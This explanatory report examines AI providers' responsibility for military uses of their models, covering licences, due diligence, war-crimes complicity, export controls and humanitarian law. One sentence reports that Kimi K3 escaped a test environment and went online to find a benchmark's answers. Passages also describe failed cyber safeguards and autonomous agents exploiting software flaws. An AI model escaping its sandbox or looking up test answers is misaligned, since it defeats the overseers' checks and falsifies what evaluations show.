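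The paper is good evidence that military researchers broke Meta's terms, because they described the work themselves, but it does little to show that Llama made the Chinese army stronger. The team reported that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how it had measured this or say whether the tool was in service. Joelle Pineau, who then led AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have achieved much.

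Meta told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and against its policy, but it announced no lawsuit. It also said that one outdated American model was irrelevant given how heavily China was investing in AI.

On 4 November 2024, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it was making Llama available to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. The partners included Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI, which was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weaknesses. Meta can hardly have recruited more than a dozen companies over a weekend, so the embarrassment of the report probably affected when and how it presented a decision it had already made.

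Meta kept the public ban and granted exceptions, much as Anthropic does with its tailored contracts. It later extended the exceptions to close US allies, and in September 2025 to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the EU. Ukraine was not on the list, so a Ukrainian volunteer who uses Llama to plan attack drones breaks the same rule as the Chinese researchers.

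Lockheed Martin had needed Meta's permission because it has lawyers, American assets and a reputation to protect, whereas the Chinese researchers could use the model once they had the files. Until November 2024, the ban therefore restricted US defence contractors far more than it restricted the PLA. Supporters of unrestricted release say military clauses normally have this effect. Their case is strong when the banned user is a foreign army, but the contractors' behaviour shows that a clause can work on companies with assets and reputations at risk.

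### Enforcing a licence against a foreign army

Meta would have been the obvious claimant in a lawsuit over ChatBIT, because the Llama licence is an agreement between Meta and whoever accepts it. A civilian harmed by a tool built on Llama would have to persuade a court that the licence was meant to benefit him, which would be difficult because none of its terms provide for that.

Llama's licence applies Californian law and sends disputes to Californian courts. Under the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, those courts generally cannot hear cases against foreign states or their agencies, but there is an exception for commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. In a 1992 case about Argentine bonds, the Supreme Court held that the kind of act, not the state's purpose, determines whether it is commercial. Meta could argue that accepting a software licence is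 an ordinary commercial act, even when soldiers do it. The argument might succeed, though the PLA institutes could reply that two scientists copying a free file did no business with Meta.

If the court took the case, Meta would have to prove its losses. A breach of contract claim would establish that the use was forbidden, but Meta gave Llama away, so its financial loss would be close to zero. Copyright law offers stronger remedies, but it may not protect model weights, because US copyright requires a human author and an automated training process sets the weights.

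Winning in an American court would change little. The court could order the researchers to delete Llama, but nobody could inspect a Chinese military network to check that they had. Meta could not collect damages by seizing the army's equipment, because the 1976 Act protects military property under the control of a foreign defence agency. If Meta sued in China instead, judges there would have to enforce an American company's policy against their own country's armed forces.

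A licence gives a provider limited power even over its own government. When a US agency uses a copyrighted work without permission, the owner can claim money in a special federal court but cannot get an order to stop the use.

Cornelißen found no clause in Ergo's licence that chooses a law or a court, so the parties would first have to argue about where to hold the case. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg. This gives a European claimant's lawyers a starting point but does not help them reach an army elsewhere.

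Licences work better against people and companies that depend on others' cooperation. Cornelißen reports that modified versions of Ergo without its safeguards were circulating on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, a day after the release. Anyone who uses these versions breaks the licence, and Amazon can ask the site to remove them. Hosting platforms can also block accounts, including those of malware operators whose programs send requests to an open model hosted on the platform.

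### What a developer can do before release

Before release, a developer can test the model, leave dangerous material out of the training data, delay the release, and publish what it knows about the model's faults. Moonshot took most of these measures in 2026.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. To measure the effect of the removal, Moonshot also trained a version with the material left in and tested how well each model could exploit real software flaws.

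| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over its predecessor, Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as it did. Hacking skill evidently comes from much more than texts about hacking, since a model that can find and repair faults in ordinary programs has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

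Moonshot did achieve its aim. Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open model instead of lower. An army that wanted an open model for hacking could download DeepSeek's, so the cuts probably prevented few attacks, but they did keep Moonshot from giving attackers a better model than they could already get for free. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls the company's frankness about this unusual for a model launch.

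Leaving material out of training data works best for narrow, specialised knowledge, and most of what people ask models about in war is more general. A developer could not remove the knowledge that helps a volunteer drone maker steady a drone carrying a bomb without also removing what a farmer needs to steady one carrying a camera. Even knowledge of software flaws has two uses, because a hospital's technicians look for the same weaknesses as an attacker.

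Testing protects people only if a bad result can stop or change the release. In a preliminary assessment published on 23 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to prevent offensive cyber operations, Forkast reports. K3 also scored 32 per cent on one test of exploiting software flaws, against 24 per cent for an earlier open model. Moonshot published K3's weights four days later.

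OpenAI relied more on its tests when it decided to release gpt-oss in August 2025. Outsiders would be able to train the model further, so OpenAI's researchers did this first, trying to make copies as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copies remained weaker than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and the company concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what existing open models could do. In July, it had postponed the release to allow more safety tests.

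Delaying the release of a model's weights can also let a developer learn from hosted use while it can still correct the model. Moonshot AI offered K3.1 Pro through its own services from 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A developer could notice a glaring fault in those twelve days, but it could hardly learn how soldiers use a model.

Warnings take the developer little effort to write. Amazon states that it did not design or test Ergo for uses that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as choosing between job applicants. A similar note on military use could list the languages a model translates badly and say how often its summaries contain invented details. IHL requires states to review new weapons. Officials conducting these reviews may have no supplier to ask about software built on an open-weight model, so they need this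 information more than a customer with a contract does.

### Whether release ends the developer's responsibility

Critics object that by publishing a model's weights, a developer gives up every duty it would have had later. It cannot close the account of a unit that commits war crimes, and will probably never learn that the unit uses its model. On this view, open release is a way of avoiding responsibility, and a company should not escape blame for being unable to act, because it chose to give up that ability.

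Supporters reply that makers of general tools are not responsible for what every buyer does with them. Armed groups have mounted machine guns on Toyota pick-ups since at least the 1980s, and few people blame Toyota for the fighting. Farmers and aid workers drive the same trucks. A language model has even more peaceful uses than a truck, and its developer knows less about who has it.

The comparison is fair for most requests. If a small open model helps someone tune a flight controller, it adds little to what hobbyists' forums already offer, and blaming the developer for the bomb would mean blaming every author of a drone manual too. The comparison fits less well when a developer has measured a dangerous ability in its model and knows that release will spread it. Toyota can also stop supplying a dealer who sells to a militia, and it can recall trucks with faulty brakes. A developer that releases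 weights knows beforehand that it won't be able to cut off users or recall the model, which is a reason to demand more care from it before release than from a company that hosts its model.

How much more depends on what the release adds to the models people can already download. OpenAI and Moonshot both used roughly this standard, which is sensible for a single decision but works badly when every developer relies on it. Moonshot's open models went from solving a third of the hacking tasks to four-fifths within a few months, and the company could still point to a competitor with a higher score. If every developer only has to stay below the best open model, the least careful developer sets the limit for all of them.

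Providers also keep some duties after release. Moonshot still sells access to its models, Scientific American notes, so it has the same powers over those customers as any other host. It can also correct later versions and publish faults as people find them. In August, after Moonshot had released the weights, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and went online to find the answers to a benchmark. Moonshot could fix the copy on its own servers and warn everyone else, but a warning does not reach a military unit that downloaded the files in July and runs them on a computer with no internet connection.

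## The view that suppliers owe care under humanitarian and human rights standards

Suppose a flaw in that copy of Kimi K3 leads the unit to bomb the wrong building. The people inside never accepted Moonshot's licence, and they may have no vote in the country whose army runs the model. Supporters of the last of the four views start with what a provider owes the people in that building. They think a company that supplies a party to a conflict should work out what harm its product is likely to do, avoid contributing to violations, and act when it learns of one, even if the contract lets the customer continue.

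### The case for a duty to outsiders

The ICRC encourages technology companies to assess how their products might be used in armed conflict, avoid contributing to violations of IHL, and reduce the risks to civilians. It does not tell them to refuse to work with armies, and it accepts that careful use of decision-support software, which analyses data for a human who then decides, can help officers locate civilians and choose weapons that harm fewer of them. A provider might therefore owe it to civilians to improve its product rather than refuse to supply it.

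Human Rights Watch goes further and wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system, including generative models, until they have rules that guarantee reliable systems and informed human decisions. It expects companies to carry out human rights due diligence, which means finding out how their business may harm people and addressing those harms.

The main standard for that work is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). Under the Principles, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, even where the state cannot or will not, and in armed conflict they should also respect the standards of IHL. A supplier therefore still has to ask who may get hurt after a lawful government has approved a use, and this is the main disagreement with the argument from democratic authority, which lets the supplier stop asking at that point.

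On this view, providers must also do more than set red lines. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's red lines cover translation, yet an Israeli intelligence officer saw targeting errors caused by faulty machine translation of Arabic. A provider that looked for likely harm would have had reason to test its model on Palestinian Arabic before an army used it on intercepted calls.

How a company should respond to a harm depends on how it was involved. *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025), a training guide for the UN Development Programme (UNDP), distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it and only being linked to it. A provider causes a harm if its own conduct is enough to produce it, for instance if it leaks an aid group's interviews with torture survivors. The provider should then stop that conduct and make amends.

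A provider contributes to harm if it makes harm caused by someone else more likely or more serious. For example, it might sell an army a translation model while hiding the model's poor results in the local dialect. It should then stop contributing, make amends for its share of the harm and press the army to change. If an officer misuses an ordinary chatbot account that the provider knows nothing about, the provider is probably only linked to the harm. In that case it should use whatever influence it has, but it need not compensate the victims itself.

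Not knowing a user's plans therefore reduces a provider's duties but does not remove them. Under the Guiding Principles, a company with too many customers to examine them all may begin with the areas where the danger is greatest. A chatbot provider cannot investigate every farmer who asks for help with an unstable drone, but it can examine its contracts with defence ministries, its cloud partners' military customers and its model's performance in the languages of current wars.

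The more severe a customer's abuse, the sooner a company should expect to see change. If it cannot influence the customer, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing what harm that would do. Cutting off every Ukrainian ministry over one unit's conduct, for example, would also disrupt mine clearance. A cutoff can be narrower, as when Microsoft disabled only some services to one part of Israel's defence ministry.

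### What heightened due diligence involves

In ordinary due diligence, a company looks for harm to people's rights. In heightened due diligence, it also looks at whether its business makes a conflict longer or more violent. UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), a summary of its guide for companies, states that business in conflict areas "is never neutral". A provider that gives the same answer to a Russian and a Ukrainian volunteer maker treats them equally, but the answer may help one side more than the other.

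Companies should do this work during and after a conflict, and where one is likely. Warning signs include militia recruitment, suspended state institutions and blocked communications. Miller and colleagues advise companies to do it when in doubt. A provider with users in most of the world will always have some in a war zone, so it has to decide which products and customers to examine first. The table applies the guide's eight steps to a provider whose model translates intercepted calls for an army.

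| Step | What the company does | What the translation provider might do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the conflict | Study who is fighting, over what, and what restrains them | Learn whose calls the army intercepts and how it has used such intelligence before |
| 2. Identify impacts | Connect its products and partners to the conflict and to people's rights | Trace sales through cloud partners and ask how a wrong word could lead to a strike |
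| 3. Set priorities | Rank harms by gravity, number of people affected and difficulty of repair | Deal with errors that could get someone killed before errors of style |
| 4. Plan a response | Decide what to change itself and what to press others to change | Flag uncertain passages and ask the army to have an Arabic speaker check them |
| 5. Check the plan | Consult the people affected and look for side effects on the conflict | Ask Palestinian linguists and rights groups to try the model |
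| 6. Carry it out | Build the plan into contracts, procedures and staff incentives | Make military sales conditional on the review |
| 7. Report | Tell the public what it has done without endangering anyone | Publish error rates for each dialect |
| 8. Repeat | Keep the analysis up to date | Test each new version, and test again when the war changes |

The process works better for businesses like the oil company and hydropower project in the guide's case studies, whose managers can visit the villages around their sites. A provider whose model runs on a classified network may not know which villages its model affects, and the army may refuse to say. The Guiding Principles allow a company that cannot consult the people affected to ask independent experts or human rights defenders instead. These experts can judge how well a model translates a dialect but cannot know what a secret unit did with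 the translations.

Public reporting has a similar problem. Miller and colleagues warn that detailed disclosure can provoke a party to the conflict and endanger staff or local people. This is a fair reason to omit details, but a company could use it to withhold almost anything about a military customer. The early steps are therefore likely to do more good than the later ones. A provider can still insist on tests and contract terms before signing. The developer of an open-weight model has to do nearly all of this work before release.

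### Recommendations and binding rules

None of this is binding law in itself. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has guidelines for multinational companies that also call for enhanced due diligence in armed conflict. These are voluntary too, but people who think a company has ignored them can complain to a government office called a National Contact Point.

Some legislatures have made due diligence compulsory, but their laws cover little of what matters here. Since 2017, France has required companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide to publish and carry out a "vigilance plan". Mistral is probably too small to be covered. The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024, then limited it to the very largest companies and postponed it until 2029. It covers a company's own operations, its suppliers, and partners that distribute, transport or store its products,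 but not what customers do with those products, such as an army's use of a model.

The rules that do bind providers come mostly from criminal law, civil liability and trade law. Many of them depend on what the provider knew.

### Complicity in war crimes

Someone who supplies the means for a war crime can be guilty of helping to commit it. According to the Guiding Principles, the standard in most international judgments is whether the helper knowingly gave practical assistance or encouragement that had a substantial effect on the crime. Under this standard, a supplier can be guilty without wanting the crime to happen.

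The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has a stricter test for most helpers, who must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A trader who knowingly sells to a murderous militia only for the money could be guilty under the knowledge test but not under this one. Lawyers disagree about how far judges may infer purpose from continued sales. If the help goes to a group with a common criminal purpose, a separate rule applies, and knowing the group's intention can be enough. The court tries only individuals, but many countries can also prosecute companies under their own laws.

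Dutch courts have held a supplier complicit in war crimes. In the 1980s the trader Frans van Anraat sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol, a chemical used in the textile industry and to make mustard gas. Iraq used the gas against Iranians and Iraqi Kurds. A court in The Hague convicted van Anraat in 2005, and after two appeals his sentence was sixteen and a half years. The judges found that he had known what the chemical was for. They acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent.

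Van Anraat was convicted even though his product, like a general-purpose model, had innocent uses. But he shipped one chemical by the tonne to one government at war, while a provider answers millions of questions from strangers. If Yukhno's workshop uses a model's advice to build a drone that hits a Russian tank, the provider has assisted no crime. Even where a crime follows, advice on tuning a flight controller would rarely have a substantial effect on it.

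A credible warning would change the provider's position. Suppose reporters show a company that a particular unit uses a customised version of its model to choose prisoners for torture, and the company keeps improving that version. Its managers would then know about the crime, and their help might well be substantial. Under the purpose test, they could still argue that they only wanted to keep a customer.

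Several companies are usually involved between the development of a model and its use in a strike, which makes blame harder to assign. Bechrakis argues in *Code of War* that courts developed the rules on aiding and abetting without such chains in mind, in which designers influence a decision long before an officer makes it. Bechrakis wants courts to consider design choices under the existing rules, but does not propose a test for when a design choice makes someone an accomplice.

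The knowledge test also gives providers a reason not to monitor their military customers, because a provider that discovers a crime may have to act and can no longer claim ignorance. Some legal systems weaken this defence by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Guiding Principles add that proper due diligence can show that a company took every reasonable step, though it does not guarantee that a court will clear the company.

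Prosecutors may find terrorism laws easier to use. In 2022, the cement company Lafarge and its Syrian subsidiary agreed to plead guilty in the United States to conspiring to give material support to terrorist organisations in Syria, and to pay $777.78 million. Miller and colleagues mention the case when discussing legal risk in conflict zones, but the charge was not complicity in war crimes. American law forbids knowingly providing services to a group on the government's terrorist list, even without intending to help with an attack. A provider that discovered it was hosting such a group's account would have to close it.

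### Civil suits

Victims can also sue for damages, but American courts have been reluctant to hold general-purpose services responsible. After an ISIS gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google because ISIS had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in 2023. It found that the companies had treated ISIS much like their billions of other users, and that the family had not shown a close enough link between the services and the attack.

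That reasoning would probably protect a provider whose ordinary chatbot had answered a fighter's questions. It would give less protection to a provider that had built a special version for a military unit, sent engineers to help and received warnings about abuses.

Negligence claims could be more dangerous for providers, because victims would not have to prove that the company knew of a particular attack. They would have to show that it owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness led to their injuries. In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued Intel, AMD and Texas Instruments in Texas, alleging that the companies had negligently let their chips reach Russian drones and missiles. Investigators can identify the maker of a chip found in wreckage, but a model's answer leaves no such trace, and the provider or the army may hold the only record of it.

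The families of the girls killed in Minab would face further obstacles in an American court. Judges often decline to review military decisions, and the government can withhold secret evidence about what, if anything, Claude did.

### Export controls and sanctions

Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, to whom and for what use. Some American rules require a licence if the exporter knows that a product is for military use in countries such as Russia or China. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware that such use is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge if it deliberately ignores warning signs. A provider with no reason to suspect the volunteer maker would be in a better position than one that had read his messages about explosives.

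Export controls are hard to apply to AI models. They generally do not cover software that anyone can download, so most of them do not apply to open weights. US officials have also traditionally held that software is not exported to a foreigner who only uses it on a remote server, which makes ordinary use of a hosted model hard to control. This may be changing, since Shoker and Dorsey mention that the US government used export control laws against Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

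Separate American rules on arms exports require a licence to help foreigners design, build or modify weapons. An engineer at an AI company who advised Yukhno's workshop on its attack drones might need one. It is unsettled whether an answer from the company's model counts as the same kind of help. The Arms Trade Treaty bars its members from approving arms transfers that they know will be used to commit war crimes, but it covers conventional weapons, ammunition and parts, not general software.

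Sanctions depend much less on the user's plans. They forbid dealings with listed people, companies or territories even when the intended use is harmless, and American authorities can impose civil penalties even if the seller did not know it was violating them. In 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay more than $3.3 million over software and services that had reached sanctioned users, many of them in Russia or Crimea. It had sold through other companies and lacked full information about the final customers. Providers that sell models through integrators and cloud partners run the same risk. Sanctions are harder to apply to those who publish model weights openly, because they may never deal with any particular user.

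### The EU AI Act's military exclusion

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a private contractor. One reason, according to the Act's preamble, is that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force.

The Act still applies to a provider that sells the same model to armies and the public, because the model is not exclusively military. The provider must document the model, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not cover the army's own use, such as a European officer asking the model to rank targets. It probably would not cover a version built only for an army either, though the Act treats models and systems separately and its exclusion mentions only systems.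 The military version of a product may therefore come under weaker AI rules than the civilian version.

### States' duty to ensure respect for the law

Under Article 1 of all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, known as Common Article 1, states undertake "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Nearly all discussion of this duty has been about arms sales and allies. Roscini, in *Military AI and Common Article 1*, applies the duty to technology companies. A state must take all reasonable measures to prevent violations it can foresee, but it need not guarantee that nobody under its authority breaks the law.

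Roscini concludes that states should require developers of military AI to assess how their products could lead to violations and to reduce the risk. Armed forces should write testing, legal review and monitoring into purchase contracts, and officials should refuse to license an export if they can foresee that the buyer will use it unlawfully. A contract could allow "any lawful use" and still require these safeguards from the supplier.

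The duty falls on the state, so it binds a provider that does not know its users' plans only through the state's laws and contracts. Roscini's proposals also mostly concern systems built for armies, so they would affect Maven more directly than a soldier's or volunteer maker's ordinary chatbot account.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the duty extends to wars a state is not fighting. The ICRC and several states think every state must use its influence to stop violations by others, while other governments and scholars reject this. If the ICRC is right, the United States would have to consider how Israel uses American models, and France would have to consider how Mistral's foreign military customers use its models.

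### The debate over "lawful by design"

Many states now agree that developers should consider international humanitarian law while they design military AI. Developers' choices, such as which training data to use and how confident the software must be before it labels something a target, affect whether an officer can use the product lawfully. Proposals to make military AI "lawful by design" range from legal reviews during development to programming legal rules into the software.

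Bruun and Goussac, researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warned in May 2026 that this view could lead states to rely too much on their suppliers. Whether an attack is lawful depends on how and where people use a system as well as on its design. A model that works well in open desert may fail in a crowded city, and staff who do not understand its limits may trust it anyway. Bruun and Goussac also found hardly any mention of international humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of several suppliers, including Palantir and Anthropic. This is weak evidence of what the companies' staff know, since a company may employ experts it does not advertise, but it suggests that few customers ask about the law.

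Their warning applies especially to general-purpose models, because a developer cannot determine months in advance whether a particular attack will be proportionate. The developer can train the model to refuse an explicit request to bomb a hospital, but not to recognise that the coordinates in a routine planning question belong to a school if the army's own records still show a barracks.

Roscini, Bruun and Goussac all want states to check suppliers' claims. Roscini also wants legislation to make developers build compliance in, which sounds like the approach that worries Bruun and Goussac. They suggest independent testing, legal reviews and contracts that force suppliers to disclose what the lawyers need to know. This leaves a provider with a duty to be honest about where its model fails, which it can do without knowing a user's plans.

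### Independent testing

Shoker and Dorsey complain that leading AI companies mostly set their own safety tests, and do not use tests of military decision support to decide whether a model is ready to sell. A new Illinois law on catastrophic risks mostly follows the companies' own list of dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons. In 2025, the Pentagon cut the staff of its centre for protecting civilians from roughly 40 people to nine.

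They want states to prove before deployment that a system can work within the law, and to let independent auditors examine it. The auditors would have to test the model with the data, screens, staff and time pressure of a real operation, because an officer who would catch a mistake in ten minutes may miss it in 20 seconds. Roscini adds that reviews must continue after deployment, since updates can change how a model behaves. Human Rights Watch cautions that data from one war may be a poor guide to how a system will perform in another.

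Neither side of a contract could run such a test alone, because the provider may never see the classified operation and the army may not understand the model. Outside auditors would need access to both the model and the operation, and commanders may object that this takes too long in a war. Delay could even lead to more civilian deaths if the software helps officers avoid them, but the public evidence that it does is poor. The monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war, but that figure does not show whether AI raised or lowered the number.

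### Where states stand

Governments have made several voluntary declarations on military AI since 2023, and the UN General Assembly arranged informal talks on the subject in Geneva in June 2026. Human Rights Watch finds the declarations too vague because they refer to "responsibility" but contain little about what existing law requires. None of the declarations gives the public a way to hold providers accountable.

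Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 member countries. In early September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The countries interpreted it differently, and a United Nations transcript records Turkey's view that the text's references to human control and judgement set no new legal standards.

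The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that midway through the treaty's review conference in November, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement. But decisions there need every member's consent, and Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text through the last night, replacing "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removing a reference to prohibitions.

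On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years developing "an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They left open whether it would be legally binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, considers this a failure because Russia or the United States can still veto binding rules. The conference president is more hopeful and expects the work to settle which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate.

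The instrument is unlikely to cover general-purpose models in much detail. An earlier draft definition in CCW GGE LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. A model alone does not fit that description, but it could become part of such a system if an integrator connected it to a weapon. A weapon would still count as autonomous under the draft if people had set the kind of target beforehand, so the definition could cover some systems that OpenAI's July principles appear to allow.

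The ICRC does not consider software that advises a human decision-maker to be an autonomous weapon either. If the final instrument follows the draft, it will not cover the chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, nor will it cover Maven as long as officers approve each target.

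## When help from a model costs a civilian protection from attack

Under existing law, civilians who participate directly in hostilities lose their protection from attack, and some of what they do with a model's help counts as direct participation. No treaty defines the term. The ICRC tried to clarify it at five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each with 40 to 50 legal experts. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) then set out the ICRC's own conclusions, including a test with three conditions, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation.

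### The ICRC's test

To meet the threshold of harm, an act must be likely to damage the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure people or destroy objects that the law protects. Military harm need not be violent. Tapping the phones of the enemy's high command or clearing mines that the enemy laid is enough. Cutting off a town's electricity is not enough unless it also hampers the enemy's forces.

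The direct causation test separates taking part in the fighting from supporting the wider war effort. The act must bring about the harm "in one causal step", which excludes work that only gives one side the means to fight, such as designing, making or paying for weapons. Without this limit, much of the population of a country at war could become a target. The test does not depend on whether the act was indispensable. An army cannot fight without ammunition, but the people who make it keep their protection from attack. A lookout at an ambush loses that protection even if two others were also keeping watch.

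On its own, the one-step rule would cover hardly anyone in a modern air strike except the person who fires. Melzer therefore also counts acts that are an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. In a drone strike, this covers the pilot and the people who mark the target, gather the data and relay the orders. How close a person is to the harm in time or place does not matter, so planting a mine is direct participation even if the mine explodes months later, while cooking for soldiers in a trench is not.

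Belligerent nexus means that the act must be designed to cause the harm in support of one party to the conflict and to the detriment of another. The test is the purpose an observer could infer from the act, not the person's private motives. Stealing an army truck to sell it does not meet this condition, and neither does shooting a looting soldier in self-defence. Clearing enemy mines can be harmful enough to count, but the farmer who looks for mines with a camera drone keeps his protection because he is doing it to plough his field.

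### How long the loss of protection lasts

Under the treaty rule, civilians lose protection only "for such time as" they participate directly in hostilities. Melzer counts preparation for a specific attack and the journey there and back as part of that time. It ends when the person has put the weapon away and gone on to something else. A hacker makes no journey, so he or she loses protection only during the attack and the preparation for it.

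Suppose an accountant flies an attack drone against Russian positions every Saturday, without orders from anyone. According to Melzer, the accountant is a lawful target on Saturdays and regains protection each time the flying ends. Critics call this a revolving door. Melzer accepts the term but defends the result, because soldiers cannot reliably predict what a civilian will do from what he has done before, and guessing would get other civilians killed. By contrast, people who fight continuously for an organised armed group stop being civilians until they leave that role, so the enemy may attack them even while they sleep.

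The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* rejects the "revolving door", under which people who repeatedly participate in hostilities would regain protection between attacks. Israel's Supreme Court took an intermediate position in 2006, holding that someone who has joined an armed organisation and carries out a series of attacks remains a target while resting between them, but that soldiers should arrest a civilian participant rather than kill him if they can.

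### What military critics reject

The ICRC's guidance is not binding, because only states can make the law of war. The ICRC presents it as its own view, which not all of its experts shared. In its *Manual*, the Defense Department sets no fixed test and weighs the circumstances of each act. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017) contrasts this approach with the ICRC's. The American reading also covers some acts that substantially help an enemy to keep fighting, even if they are more than one causal step from the harm.

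The most heated disagreement at the meetings was about how much force attackers may use. Melzer argues that they may use no more than they need, even against a civilian who has lost protection. For example, an unarmed person in a restaurant might phone targeting information to an air force. If the other side firmly controls the area, its soldiers may be able to arrest the caller at no extra risk. One group of experts replied that the law of war contains no duty to capture rather than kill.

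The ICRC's test is the better guide for a civilian who wants to know in advance what the law allows the enemy to do, because the outcome of a test that weighs everything is hard to predict. But the enemy may prefer the broader reading or ignore both, so a civilian who keeps legal protection may still be attacked.

### Six acts with a model's help

Whether a civilian loses protection from attack depends on what they do, not on whether they got help from a chatbot, a manual or a friend. The verdicts below apply the ICRC's conditions to acts that a general-purpose model could plausibly support.

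| Act | Direct participation? | Reason | Contested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling attack drones at home | No | It builds up capacity for attacks that others will plan | Yes. The ICRC's experts split over homemade weapons. |
| Flying an attack drone | Yes | The flight causes the harm | No |
| Reporting troop positions through an app | Yes, if the report serves a particular attack | It is then part of that attack | Yes, for reports that go into a general database |
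| Translating intercepted radio | Yes, if the translation goes to a unit preparing an attack | Analysing tactical intelligence for attackers is part of the attack | Yes, for routine translation with no attack in view |
| Writing attack code | No for writing it, yes for running it against a military target | Designing a weapon is indirect, and using it is direct | Yes, if the author hands it over knowing the target |
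| Planning an evacuation of civilians | No | It is not meant to harm the enemy | No |

The volunteer makers in Kyiv have the most to gain from the distinction between making weapons and using them. Experts at the ICRC's meetings generally agreed that workers in an ammunition factory keep their protection, but remained divided about people who build improvised bombs or missiles for armed groups, because a bomb-maker in a workshop may be preparing one particular attack. A workshop that makes 100 drones a month for whichever brigade needs them looks more like a factory. But a maker who fits a drone with its charge for a strike that evening is probably taking a direct part in hostilities. Under the American manual, assembling weapons close to the time or place of their use also counts as direct participation.

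A workshop can be a lawful target even when the civilians working in it are not. Melzer gives the example of a civilian who drives ammunition from a factory to a port. The truck is a lawful target but the driver is not, so an attacker has to count the driver's probable death as civilian harm when judging whether the attack is proportionate. By the same reasoning, a strike on the workshop could lawfully kill the volunteers in the basement, even though nobody may target them.

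Reports on troops vary more. The experts discussed a woman who repeatedly looked into a building where soldiers had taken cover, so that she could tell attackers where they were. They thought the importance of her information to the attack was decisive. Rodenhäuser and colleagues stress that using a phone near the fighting, even apparently to film soldiers, is not enough by itself for a civilian to lose protection. In 2022 Ukraine's government launched a Telegram bot called eVorog for reporting Russian troops. Someone who reports a column on a particular road may never find out whether the message led to artillery fire within minutes or was only stored in a database.

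Whether a translator keeps civilian protection also depends on the purpose of the translation. An aid volunteer who asks a model to translate Russian radio chatter so that he can choose a safe road for an ambulance gathers the same information as an artillery unit's translator, but he keeps his protection because he does not mean to harm anyone. The evacuation planner also keeps hers, even if the cars she sends out happen to block an army's route. She would lose it if she blocked the road to let retreating fighters escape.

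### Giving an autonomous system only a goal

The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, predates language models that can write attack code, and its experts could not agree whether someone who supplies malware knowing its hostile purpose participates directly in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) considers what happens when the software also makes most of the decisions during the attack. It assumes that the required harm and nexus to the conflict are present and examines only causation, in three scenarios.

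In the first scenario, a volunteer asks a language model to draft a script that will flood a Russian military network with traffic. He edits the script and launches it himself. In the second scenario, an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) proposes each move in a break-in and waits for a hacker to approve it. Both people participate directly in hostilities, because they decide on every harmful act themselves.

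In the third, a hacker tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then starts the system and leaves it alone. Over hours or days the agents choose the flaws, write the code and adapt to the defences. Researchers showed in 2024 that a team of agents could exploit flaws nobody had yet reported. Saito and colleagues know of no volunteer hacker in the war in Ukraine who has used such a system, but models have improved greatly since the 2024 tests. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unreported flaws by itself.

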